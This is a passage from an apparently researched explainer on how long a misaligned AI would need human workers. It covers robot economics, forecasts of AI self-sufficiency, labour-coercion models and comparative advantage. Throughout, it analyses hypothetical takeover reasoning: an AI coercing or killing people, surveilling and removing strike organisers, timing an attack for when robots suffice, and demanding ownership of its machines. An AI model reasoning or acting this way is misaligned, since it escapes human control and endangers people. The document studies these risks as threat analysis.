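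Starting with a much smaller investment would delay a robot economy by only about seven years. If investors put 13 per cent of national income into fully automated industry, total output would double in about five years. If they put in 0.1 per cent, it would take about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but automated industry would double in size about once a year, and seven doublings would multiply it by 128. An AI that controlled a few companies could therefore reach the same point as one that ran a whole country, several years later.

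Rapid growth would also shorten the time a robot ought to last. In an ordinary economy, a 30,000-dollar robot that works for five years is better value than a 10,000-dollar robot that works for one, since five of the cheaper robots cost 50,000 dollars. But if money invested in factories doubles every year, the AI needs to set aside only 5,000 dollars now to buy a 10,000-dollar robot next year, and 2,500 for the year after. All five then cost it about 19,400 dollars today, less than the durable robot. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that cheaper, short-lived equipment is one of several changes that could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. A fast-growing AI would therefore need robots to last well beyond their payback time, but not as long as a person's career.

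### If one task in twenty still needs people

Binder argues that growth would barely slow at first if robots could do everything except the last few per cent of tasks that Lee expects to remain. If robots take over tasks that filled 95 per cent of 100 workers' time, the remaining tasks need only five workers. The other 95 can move to those tasks, so there is enough human labour for output to grow 20-fold. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years, and Binder expects somebody to have automated the last tasks by then.

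The economists Jones and Tonetti emphasize the limits on output instead. They treat tasks as links in a chain, so total production stays finite if some tasks lag behind, even if output of the others is unlimited. Both points can be true, because a factor of 20 is a limit but still allows a lot of growth. If people had to do a fifth of all tasks, output could grow only fivefold before the economy ran out of workers.

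The 20-fold figure also assumes that workers can get to the remaining tasks, which Lee points out are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs somebody for the 1 per cent of its work that robots can't do, an unemployed accountant in Toronto can't help until she has moved there and learned the job. An AI could shorten her training by instructing her through an earpiece, but she would still have to move. Local labour shortages would probably arise during the first few doublings, long before the world as a whole ran out of people.

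If Binder is right, an AI in this position would want more human workers as its economy grew. It would need 5% of them at first and all of them once output had risen 20-fold. Growth would reduce its need for people only once machines began to take over the remaining tasks.

### Which jobs an AI would give to people

At first an AI would have little choice but to use people for most work, because some 54,000 robots, most of them outside factories, cannot run the world's mines and power stations. It would do best to put its few good robots where they save the most and hire people for everything else. Binder expects that a rush to build robots would raise the price of machinery and possibly draw more people into factories while it lasted. If extra demand doubled the price of a 30,000-dollar robot, its payback time would double, so the shortage would favour hiring people for a while, even for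 jobs that robots could do.

As robots became plentiful, the AI would replace people job by job. Robots would first take over repetitive, continuous work where mistakes are easy to fix, such as moving boxes through a warehouse at night. People would keep their advantage in jobs that come up rarely, take place somewhere hard to rebuild, or could go wrong at great expense. Lee mentions climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect cables. People would also keep their advantage longer where wages are low, so a robot could replace a warehouse worker in Rotterdam well before it was worth sending the same model to Dhaka.

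A misaligned AI might choose robots even where people were cheaper, because robots could not strike or talk to the police. If a robot cost 40 dollars an hour and a person 30, the AI might well pay the extra 10 for work inside its own data centres. If the robot wore out in a week, the difference would be 149 dollars an hour, or about 1.3 million dollars a year to fill one post around the clock. The AI might pay that much for each of a few guards and technicians, but hardly for each of the thousands of workers needed to build a power station.

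## How long an AI would depend on people, and what that would protect

An AI that hired people only for the jobs robots did badly would still fail if those people disappeared. Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient when the AIs, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would probably not survive, so some people find its dependence on humans reassuring.

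### What an AI would have to do without people

Just to keep running, the AIs would have to keep repairing the equipment they ran on. Pumps, turbines and cables wear out, so robots would have to find faults, fit spare parts and eventually make more.

Multiplying would be harder. At first the AIs could do it with software alone, since twice as many copies of a model can run on the same chips if each needs half as much computing. Once those savings ran out, each new copy would need new hardware. In Cotra's sketch, robots mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build both the buildings that hold the chips and the power stations that run them. Other robots would have to make the equipment for every step, such as excavators and lithography machines.

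Over a longer period, the AIs would run short of fuels and materials and need to find substitutes. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare disasters, such as solar storms that can knock out power grids. Cotra therefore expects them to need science and technology far beyond anything people have developed.

An AI that could do all this would still not be self-sufficient until it had the machines in place. Suppose an AI could run every power station, but people still did the repairs because nobody had bought the robots. If everyone died that night, the AI would have no robots to fix a broken turbine, though it might improvise. Cotra expects the gap between having the ability and having the machines to be short. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical obstacles would delay automation within the AI industry by more than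 a couple of years once AIs could do the work.

No large part of the economy has come close to running without people. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that removing people from any major sector would still cut its output by 100 per cent, as it always has. A modern farm has far better machines than a medieval one, but they would all stand idle without people. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything at all by themselves. A chip factory that had reached adequacy would still stop if an electrical transformer failed and no machine could install a new one, so the AIs would need every sector that supplied them to keep running. Cotra expects a confusing period in which a few people still do odd jobs and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

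### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks AIs could probably keep growing and developing for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036. Lee gives a self-sufficient AI population less than a 10 per cent chance of existing within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

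These are judgements, not calculations. Lee's draws on how slowly delivery robots and self-driving cars have spread, but people engineered those. An AI that could do the engineering itself might move faster, though it would still have to wait for factories to be built. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall.

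Lee doubts that robots will soon match human bodies, and he also doubts that AIs would know enough to run factories. Much of what keeps a factory running is tacit knowledge, which workers have but no document records. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

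Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AIs to do these jobs, because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. The first answer is better, because an AI that had watched the engineers for years would start with more than textbooks. But it covers only jobs that somebody had thought worth recording. Experiments could fill some of the gaps, but their speed would depend on the factory as well as the AI. If a batch of chips takes three months to make, an AI that learns from each batch before starting the next gets four rounds of results a year, however fast it thinks. It could test many settings in each round if it had enough machines.

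Cotra and Lee also disagree about how strong the incentive to automate would be. Lee points out that replacing the staff of a chip factory would save thousands of salaries but might not make the machines run much faster. Cotra replies that the larger profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply, and countries that want their own factories lack trained workers. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that the routine jobs are already automated and that the remaining repair work depends on know-how that is hard to write down.

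If suppliers are slow to automate, Cotra expects AI companies to take over more of the supply chain. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) describes a possible example, the Terafab plant that Tesla and SpaceX have started building in Texas to make chips for AI, cars and humanoid robots. The plant shows that an AI company will try to make its own chips, but not that it can do so without people. Musk also has a long record of overpromising.

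Profit is a weak reason to replace the last few workers, so ordinary competition could go on reducing the number of people AIs need for many years without bringing it to zero. A misaligned AI that wanted to be rid of people would have its own reason to replace those workers too, however much it cost.

Such an AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. She imagines these machines running the AIs' code and multiplying within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Suppose the first machine weighed as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, and the number of machines doubled every three hours. There would be about a gram of them after five days and a tonne after another two and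 a half, if they had enough food and did not overheat.

Machines of this kind can exist, since bacteria do, but nobody knows how to make one that runs a computer program or builds a power station. Lee thinks enough intelligent AI would probably find a way, though it might need a new kind of technology that took decades to develop. Cotra does not think anyone can be confident that the chance is small. If she is right, counting robots could make people feel safer than they are, because a laboratory might produce one of these machines while factories were still struggling to build good robots.

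On the robot route, Lee would change his mind if humanoid robots became more numerous, more capable, cheaper and easier to repair sooner than he expected. The rapid growth in shipments is some evidence against his view, though research firms disagree about how many of the shipped robots do industrial work. Cotra would forecast a later date if progress in general-purpose robotics stalled over the next few years.

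### How many people an AI would need

Self-sufficiency is all-or-nothing, and much could change before an AI reached it. A more informative measure is how many people a given population of AIs needs. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions. She argues that the danger would change once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of willing or coerced helpers might then be enough. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would have to keep something like a normal society going, with shops, schools and hospitals, but it could house 2,000 workers in a single guarded town.

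Cotra thinks that millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of people to help them. Lee thinks they would need more, because the awkward remaining tasks are spread across so many mines, forests and cable tunnels. He is unsure whether the number of people would be in the millions, tens of millions or higher. He also argues that if a thousand workers were enough, the AI could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

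His last point suggests that the stage Cotra fears might be brief. If each job cost about an extra 1.3 million dollars a year, as estimated earlier, replacing 1,000 people with such robots would cost 1.3 billion dollars a year, which a large company could afford. Replacing 10 million would cost 13 trillion, more than a tenth of what the world produces. By the time an AI needed only a thousand people, it could probably afford to replace them, provided that such poor robots could do their jobs at all.

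The number of people an AI would have reason to keep also grows with the length of time it depends on them. A few thousand technicians might keep some data centres running for a month on stored fuel and spare parts. Over ten years, the AIs would also need chip makers, miners, and farmers to feed all these workers. If Lee's median of fifty years is right, most of today's workers will have retired before AIs can do without people, so the AIs would also need families to raise and teach the next generation.

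Cotra wants somebody to study the supply chain that AIs run on, recording what people and machines each do at TSMC, in power stations and elsewhere. The researchers would then estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and repeat the estimate over time. This would replace guesses about the present number with evidence and show how it was changing, though it would not settle how soon robots will improve.

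The tables Binder uses to trace what each industry buys from the others could provide a first estimate of how many people the AIs would need. Suppose the AIs use up 100 billion dollars' worth of hardware and electricity a year, and every industry spends half its revenue on supplies from other industries. Total production is then 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 billion dollars a year. At five workers for every million dollars of production, the AIs need a million people. If half of all work goes into feeding, housing and caring for the workers, the total doubles to two million.

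Averages like these can hide a small group that everything depends on. If only 200 people can repair a certain machine, losing them might stop production as surely as losing 20,000 miners would. A useful study would also have to establish, for each task, how long the AIs could continue after the workers stopped, and whether newcomers following instructions could take over.

### What dependence would protect

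An AI that relied on present-day industry would destroy itself by killing everyone, according to AI Impacts, a research organisation. People run the power grid, and AI processors last only about five to seven years. Replacing the processors requires a global supply chain whose workers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads.

That argument is strong against an AI that wants to survive and understands its position, but "suicide" may overstate how soon it would die. Suppose chips fail at random and last six years on average. About 19 per cent would still work after ten years and 4 per cent after twenty. An AI that could manage with 1 per cent of today's chips would have nearly 28 years to learn to make more, if it kept them powered. A few robots might scavenge solar panels and spare parts from empty cities. But they might also wear out before they had rebuilt a chip factory, so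 an AI that could wait would be taking an unnecessary risk by acting sooner.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) makes a similar point with a mathematical model in which people restore an AI population after shocks that would otherwise destroy it. If each AI generation has a probability p of suffering such a shock, and M of these generations fit into one human generation, then without people, an AI population that cannot restore itself dies out within one human generation with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)<sup>M</sup>. With a 1 per cent risk and 100 generations, that minimum is about 63 per cent. In the model, such a population therefore cannot eliminate the people who sustain it without endangering itself.

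In the model, people's capacity to restore AIs also rises with their numbers, which makes a larger population more valuable to the AIs. In practice, this benefit could level off. For example, if 10,000 technicians could restart every data centre, a larger population would not make the AIs any safer.

The think tank RAND reached a related conclusion in a 2025 study of how an AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to maintain it. Some people would survive the first attack, and the AI could not hunt them down if it stopped working when society collapsed. A disease that killed 99.99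 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

An AI's dependence on people is a real obstacle to human extinction, but a much smaller one to mass death. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records an optimistic argument that superintelligence will arrive before AI can maintain itself, so an AI that brought down civilisation would die and some people would survive. That could be true even if billions of people died first.

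Dependence on people also would not deter every AI from killing them. An AI that wanted to survive might overestimate what its robots could do without people, as Čapek's robots overestimated themselves. Another might not mind dying once it had reached its goal. Bostrom's sand-counting AI wants to survive only until it has finished counting, so if killing everyone somehow made it more likely to finish, it would not care that the power failed a year later.

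Even a careful AI that wanted to last would have reason to keep only the people who were useful to it. If it needed 10,000 workers, it would have reason to keep 10,000 people, or one in every 800,000. Allowing two other people to support each worker would raise this to 30,000. Under Cotra's guess for the present, 40 million people, it would have reason to keep only one person in 200, if it could pick out the ones it needed.

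At present an AI could not easily separate the people it needs from everyone else. A lithography engineer depends on a grocer, a bus driver and a police force, and she would be unlikely to go to work as usual if the AI had just killed her neighbours. An AI that relies on an ordinary economy therefore has some reason to keep almost everyone safe, because large-scale violence would wreck the industries it needs. This protection would weaken as the AI moved its work into separate sites with their own food and power. It might also fail if the AI used a pandemic to select which workers survive, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario.

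A particular person would be safe only if the AI could not easily replace her. It would have no use for a composer with a weak heart who cannot wire a factory. It might protect an engineer who was the only person able to fix a certain machine, but only until it had learned to fix it by watching her. One of a thousand interchangeable builders would have very little protection, because the AI could punish her to frighten the others and then hire someone else.

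An AI's dependence on people would not prevent it from taking control. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical jobs. Once in control, an AI could wait for its robots to improve, so its need for people might only delay their deaths.

People's own dependence on AI might help it gain that control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet find this too disruptive because nothing else can do the system's work. A hospital whose AI schedules operations, orders drugs and runs the ventilation might tolerate serious problems before switching it off. Independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills, and rehearsals of working without the AI would make switching it off less disruptive.

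### When need gives workers power

Workers whom an AI needs might be able to demand more than survival, but only if they were hard to replace. If it needed 10,000 builders and a million people could do the job with instructions through an earpiece, 99 per cent of them could refuse and the AI would still fill every post. Two hundred irreplaceable specialists would have a much stronger position, but they would weaken it each time they let a camera record their work. If most of them had already agreed to be recorded, the others would gain little by refusing.

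People would also have to be able to refuse together, and for long enough. If strikers have two weeks' food and the AI controls the next delivery, it can wait, as long as its machines will run for three weeks without them. It might also read their messages and remove the organisers before the strike began. People would also have to know that the AI needed them. A technician who thinks she is maintaining an ordinary office building will not know that her work gives her power over the AI.

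Being scarce might even make workers less free. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that landowners have most to gain from serfdom where land is plentiful and labour is scarce. If peasants can farm empty land for themselves, a landowner must pay them nearly everything they produce to keep them, which leaves him almost nothing. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together. Russia's government needed soldiers and paid them in estates, then tied the peasants to those estates, turning a peasantry that was free in 1550 into serfs within a century.

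An AI with plenty of ore and machinery but too few workers would face the same temptation. Domar's rule for an individual owner shows when giving in to it would pay. The owner does better with free workers only if

P<sub>f</sub> − P<sub>s</sub> > W<sub>f</sub> − W<sub>s</sub>,

where P<sub>f</sub> and P<sub>s</sub> are what a free worker and a slave produce, W<sub>f</sub> is the free worker's wage, and W<sub>s</sub> is what it costs to keep the slave alive. Suppose a free worker produces 100 dollars' worth of goods a day and earns 60, while a slave produces 70 and costs 10. The free worker leaves the owner 40 dollars and the slave leaves him 60, so he keeps slaves. If free wages fall to 20, the free worker leaves him 80, and slavery no longer pays. Cheaper robots could likewise end an AI's interest in forced labour, by making people's work worth so little that it no longer paid to force them.

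The historical evidence for Domar's theory is mixed. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* recounts the objection that serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death made labour scarce, because peasants could leave for vacant farms. Domar admitted that his theory did little to explain this. He suggested that landowners had failed to act together because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. A single AI in control of everything would have no rival employers to outbid it for workers or take in those who ran away.

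A later model, in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), accounts for both outcomes. In it, an employer can spend money on "guns", meaning any way of making refusal worse. A worker who refuses the job gets her outside option, the best life available to her elsewhere, minus the harm the employer does her before she escapes. If that life is worth 50 and the harm 30, she will accept anything worth more than 20. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable, but it may also improve their outside options, which makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think it probably was in eastern Europe, where the population fell and forced labour spread.

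Most of the model's other results would worry people working for an AI. In the model, more productive employers use more coercion, and an AI might get far more out of each worker than any human manager could. It also predicts more coercion in hard, low-skilled work, such as building to instructions from an earpiece, than in jobs that require care or skills specific to one employer, such as specialist work on chip machinery. But the model implies that workers who could live well without the AI would suffer less coercion. Farmland, savings, and power supplies that the AI did not control might protect them better than being useful to it.

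An employer may try to take away workers' alternatives. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler study 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from 1838, when slavery ended, to 1913. In their model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and imprison people who farm small plots without permission, so that working for themselves is no longer an attractive alternative to plantation work. An AI advising a government could recommend a similar policy and describe it as a plan to modernise farming.

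Any power workers had would shrink as machines replaced them. Binder expects this to affect whole countries, including ones that people still govern. He argues that governments have been accountable to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers whose governments are funded by oil have much less reason to listen to the public, he adds, and many don't. "Full automation could make every state a petrostate," he writes, since machines would supply both the income and the army.

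The comparison is persuasive about incentives, but Binder does not think the bad outcome is inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals, and he expects politics to decide how people use them. Need is also not the only thing that restrains rulers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But a Norwegian government that cancelled elections would still need police and soldiers willing to enforce its orders, whereas an AI with an army of robots would not need anyone's consent.

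## Whether people would stay useful once machines can do every task

An AI with many robots might still want to buy people's work, even if the robots could do every job better. The reason is comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why countries trade. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, so a person can have one even in a task that a machine does much better.

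### A trade between unequal partners

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 repairs, while a person can make one design or one repair. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes a repair in exchange for five designs, she gets five designs instead of the one she could have made herself, and the AI gives up five designs instead of 10.

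The AI gains more when it hires more people. If it needs 100 repairs and does them all itself, it has no time left that hour to make designs. If it hires 100 people to do the repairs, it can make 1,000 designs in that hour, pay the workers 500 of them and keep the other 500.

Both sides gain at any price between 1 and 10 designs. The price would probably be near 10 if many AIs competed for a few workers, and near 1 if a single AI did all the hiring. It couldn't go above 10, because the AI would then do its own repairs.

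Whether people and an AI gain from trading depends on how the AI's two skills compare with each other. If an AI that can make 1,000 designs an hour learned to do 1,000 repairs an hour, it would give up one design for each repair, as the person does, and neither would gain from trading. If it learned to do 10,000, people would do better to make designs and exchange each one for up to 10 repairs. People would therefore almost always have a comparative advantage in something. But as *Why I’m worried about job loss* points out, this doesn't guarantee how many jobs there are, what they pay or who gets the gains.

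### Whether the work would pay for the worker

A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay that relies on comparative advantage, argues that robots will take every job if they cost a twentieth as much as people. Any company that didn't adopt them, the reader reasons, would go out of business. That doesn't quite follow, because people could keep their jobs by accepting a twentieth of the pay. Someone who now earns 30 dollars an hour would earn 1.50, or 15 dollars for a ten-hour day. If food and shelter cost her 20 dollars a day, she would have a job but earn less than a subsistence wage, the lowest pay on which a worker can stay alive.

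Comparative advantage is fully compatible with such wages, as Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard model of an economy's output:

Y = A L<sup>a</sup> K<sup>b</sup> W<sup>c</sup>, with a + b + c = 1.

Here L is labour, including machines that can replace people, K is other equipment such as factories, W is land and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. If labour and equipment both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n<sup>−c</sup>. With c at 0.1, a millionfold expansion would cut wages to about a quarter of their old level, and technology would have to become four times as productive to restore them.

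Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His argument about physical limits does little to support the 20-year estimate, since nobody expects to reach those limits by 2045. That estimate depends more on whether machine workers multiply faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they need.

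If all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the survivors are scarce enough to demand more. Machines that could run on less than a person needs would remove this wage floor. Barnett adds that people might still live well on dividends, state benefits or charity. If an AI had taken control, they could live this way only if it let them keep their property or supported them itself.

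The trading example also leaves out the resources needed to keep the person alive. She exists whether or not she trades, so the AI compares only what she charges for the repair with what it would cost to do the repair itself. An AI that controlled the world's land and energy would have to consider whether her work was worth more than whatever else it could do with the resources she used.

Suppose that feeding, housing and heating a human worker takes 2 kilowatts around the clock, or 48 kilowatt-hours a day. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, she costs the AI $4.80 a day. She works eight hours a day in place of a robot that draws 1 kilowatt and costs $1 an hour, including $0.10 for electricity. She saves the AI $8 a day, so it gains by keeping her. Then the AI discovers a new use for energy that makes each kilowatt-hour worth $0.50. She now costs $24 a day, but the robot's cost rises only to $1.40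 an hour, so she saves the AI $11.20 a day. She works as well as before, but the AI would gain more by using the energy that supports her for something else.

### What happened to the horses

Horses lost their place in the economy in much this way. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, say the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Owners could probably have found a little more work for each horse, but not enough to cover the cost of keeping it.

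The economist Noah Smith explains in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026) that horses needed stables on expensive city land and a great deal of human care. Once motor vehicles existed, people had more profitable uses for that land and labour. The price of feed was not the main problem, since calories were getting cheaper.

Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own land and vote for governments that look after them, and these differences have protected them so far. Smith points out that the typical American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, even though machines had taken over many jobs. New kinds of work appeared faster than old ones vanished. But if machines could do the new jobs as soon as anyone thought of them, people would be closer to the position of horses, and an AI in control could take away their land and their votes.

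Some jobs might last because customers want a person to do them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives entertainment, professional sport and companionship as examples, but adds that people now keep horses largely for entertainment and keep far fewer than they used to. Yudkowsky and Soares expect there would be fewer still if someone sold an artificial horse that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. Human customers would also need a source of income, and an AI would hire human singers or footballers only if it liked watching them.

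### Scarce computing power

Smith accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but he thinks people could still have plenty of well-paid work. AI needs computing power, which will always be limited, and human brains and muscles don't use any. In his example, an AI doctor provides an appointment worth 1,000 dollars and a human doctor provides one worth 200, but the computing power the AI doctor uses could instead do electrical engineering worth 2,000 dollars. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, society gets 2,200 dollars' worth of work, compared with 1,000 from the AI doctor alone.

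The obvious objection is that computing will become very cheap. Smith replies that cheaper computing makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so diverting AI from its most valuable work means giving up more and more. This reply depends on AI not running out of valuable work. Once an AI has designed enough circuits, designing another may be worth less than seeing a patient, and the AI will then work as a doctor too. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues more generally that Smith's simplifying assumptions would not hold in an economy so unlike our own.

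Smith first published the essay in 2024, and in his 2026 version he stresses that it describes a possibility. That possibility depends on some limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. Computing power may be such a limit, but energy isn't, because people need energy too. If anyone could turn energy directly into more computing power, the owners of AI might profit from buying so much energy that other people could no longer afford food. He therefore supports laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

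Smith doubts that energy is the only thing holding back computing. According to an industry rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while the price of energy has barely changed, so something other than energy must be making chips harder to produce. This would matter to a misaligned AI as much as to a company, although an AI that had taken over could ignore the laws. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and one of his worries is an AI that demands ownership of its own machines.

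### Restrepo's model of work after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of work. He assumes that markets are competitive and that computing power grows without limit. He also assumes that a finite amount of computing power could replace any kind of work, including physical work, and he counts the energy machines use as part of that amount where necessary. He thinks other advantages could outweigh even a therapist's human touch, since a patient might prefer an AI that had the skill of the world's best therapists and was available at any hour.

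Restrepo explains why the AI in the trading example would not leave all the repairs to people for long. As computing power grew, the number of designs would keep rising while the number of repairs stayed the same. An economy that needed both would soon have more designs than it could use, so it would move some of its AI into repairs. The AI would give up 10 designs for each repair it made, so the price of a repair would settle at 10 designs. Competing AIs would bid wages up to that level, which is better for people than the 5 designs per repair in the original trade. But people could never earn more than 10 designs per repair, however rich the economy became.

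Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. He suggests energy production, food and logistics as likely bottlenecks, and arts, hospitality and customer support as possible supplementary work. In his model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. AI may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, because so many are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using computing power instead.

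If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + Σ C<sub>s</sub>H<sub>s</sub>),

where Q is the economy's computing power and A is the output from each unit of it. H<sub>s</sub> is the number of people with skill s, and C<sub>s</sub> is the computing power needed to replace one of them. An extra electrician adds exactly as much as an extra computer able to do her job, so her wage is A × C<sub>s</sub>. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them.

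Whether anyone could live on this depends on numbers nobody knows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second. At the server price Binder uses, renting that much computing power would cost about $7 to $670 an hour. The low end is close to a poverty wage in a rich country, and the high end would make everyone wealthy. Pay could also be lower, because an AI might need far fewer calculations than a brain to do a job, and the price of computing could fall a long way.

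Workers' share of total income would shrink towards zero in any case. If replacing one person took 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, replacing all eight billion would take 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Workers would receive about 1 per cent of all income once the world's computers could do 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> calculations a second. Restrepo puts today's total computing power at 10<sup>21</sup> and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>.

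More surprisingly, average wages in his model are at least as high as before AI. He imagines a few workers moving to a zone without AI, where they would produce things the old way and earn their old wages. If they had been earning less than that outside, the move would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. Workers must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone as in it, on average. Workers in some trades could still lose badly, especially if a breakthrough suddenly let AI do the last task that only they could do.

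Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if anything besides computing power and human skill is scarce. For example, farmers in the AI-free zone would have to outbid AIs for land. Barnett is less hopeful than Restrepo mainly because his model includes a fixed amount of land. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that people would receive higher rents for any land that stayed scarce. The second point assumes that people still own the land. A misaligned AI that had taken control might not respect their ownership, or allow an AI-free zone at all.

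Smith expects the value of AI's time to rise without limit, whereas in Restrepo's basic model it settles at a fixed level. But Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, so technology keeps improving. His equations imply that wages in that economy would keep rising too, though more slowly than output. Smith may therefore be right that pay would grow if people keep their rights and computing power is the only limit on the economy.

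### Why an AI would trade instead of taking

Ricardo's principle also assumes that neither side can rob the other. An AI that could take all the land and machinery would have less reason to pay for them. It could not seize labour in quite the same way, but it could force people to work. It could also design a robot that did repairs as well as a person on half the energy. Comparative advantage would then give it no reason to keep feeding the person.

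In *AI Rights for Human Safety (Salib and Goldstein, 2026)*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a legal answer to the first problem. They argue that AIs with roughly human abilities or better should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already do. At present an AI belongs to its developer, who will want to switch it off or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. This gives both the AI and people a reason to attack before the other does.

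They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. If both attack, each gets 1,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. An AI that expected people to attack would therefore attack too, to get 1,000 points instead of nothing, and it would also attack if it expected peace, to get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

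A promise not to attack would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer drug. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each bargain earns each side 3 points, and an attack by either ends trade. After 1,667 bargains each side has more than 5,000 points, so each gains more by trading than by attacking. Even then, peace isn't certain, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would signal that people intend to keep the peace.

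These calculations treat a point in the distant future as worth as much as a point now. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more bargains were needed, but this understates the difficulty. If each bargain is worth 1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.01 = 300 points, far below 5,000. Trade is the better choice only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent from one bargain to the next. That is plausible for daily bargains, since it allows a fall of almost 20 per cent a year, but not for yearly ones.

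The AI's past profits also give it no reason to remain peaceful. Even after 10,000 bargains, it would still compare what it could gain from an attack with what it could gain from future trade. Salib and Goldstein note that their result holds only if neither side knows in advance when trade will end. An AI waiting for its robots to improve might be able to predict roughly when it would no longer need people, and could plan its attack for then.

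Their second reason for peace is that war destroys things both sides want. If a war would wreck 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect only 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. But the terms get worse for people as the AI gets stronger. With a 99 per cent chance of winning the same war, the AI could expect about 79 per cent, so it would refuse any settlement that left people with more than about 21 per cent. If it could also win without damaging anything, it would leave them at most 1 per cent.

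Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. All this evidence concerns people, who could not copy themselves or design replacements for their trading partners.

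For trade to last after AI surpasses people at everything, the AI must be short of something that human workers don't use, and must always have a valuable use for more of it. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip to look for primes. There are infinitely many primes, so it would always have a use for more chips, however intelligent it became. If it is short of energy, it will do better to take the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more capable AI might solve its energy problem with fusion reactors and be left short only of chips, but it might equally well solve its chip problem first and be left short of energy.

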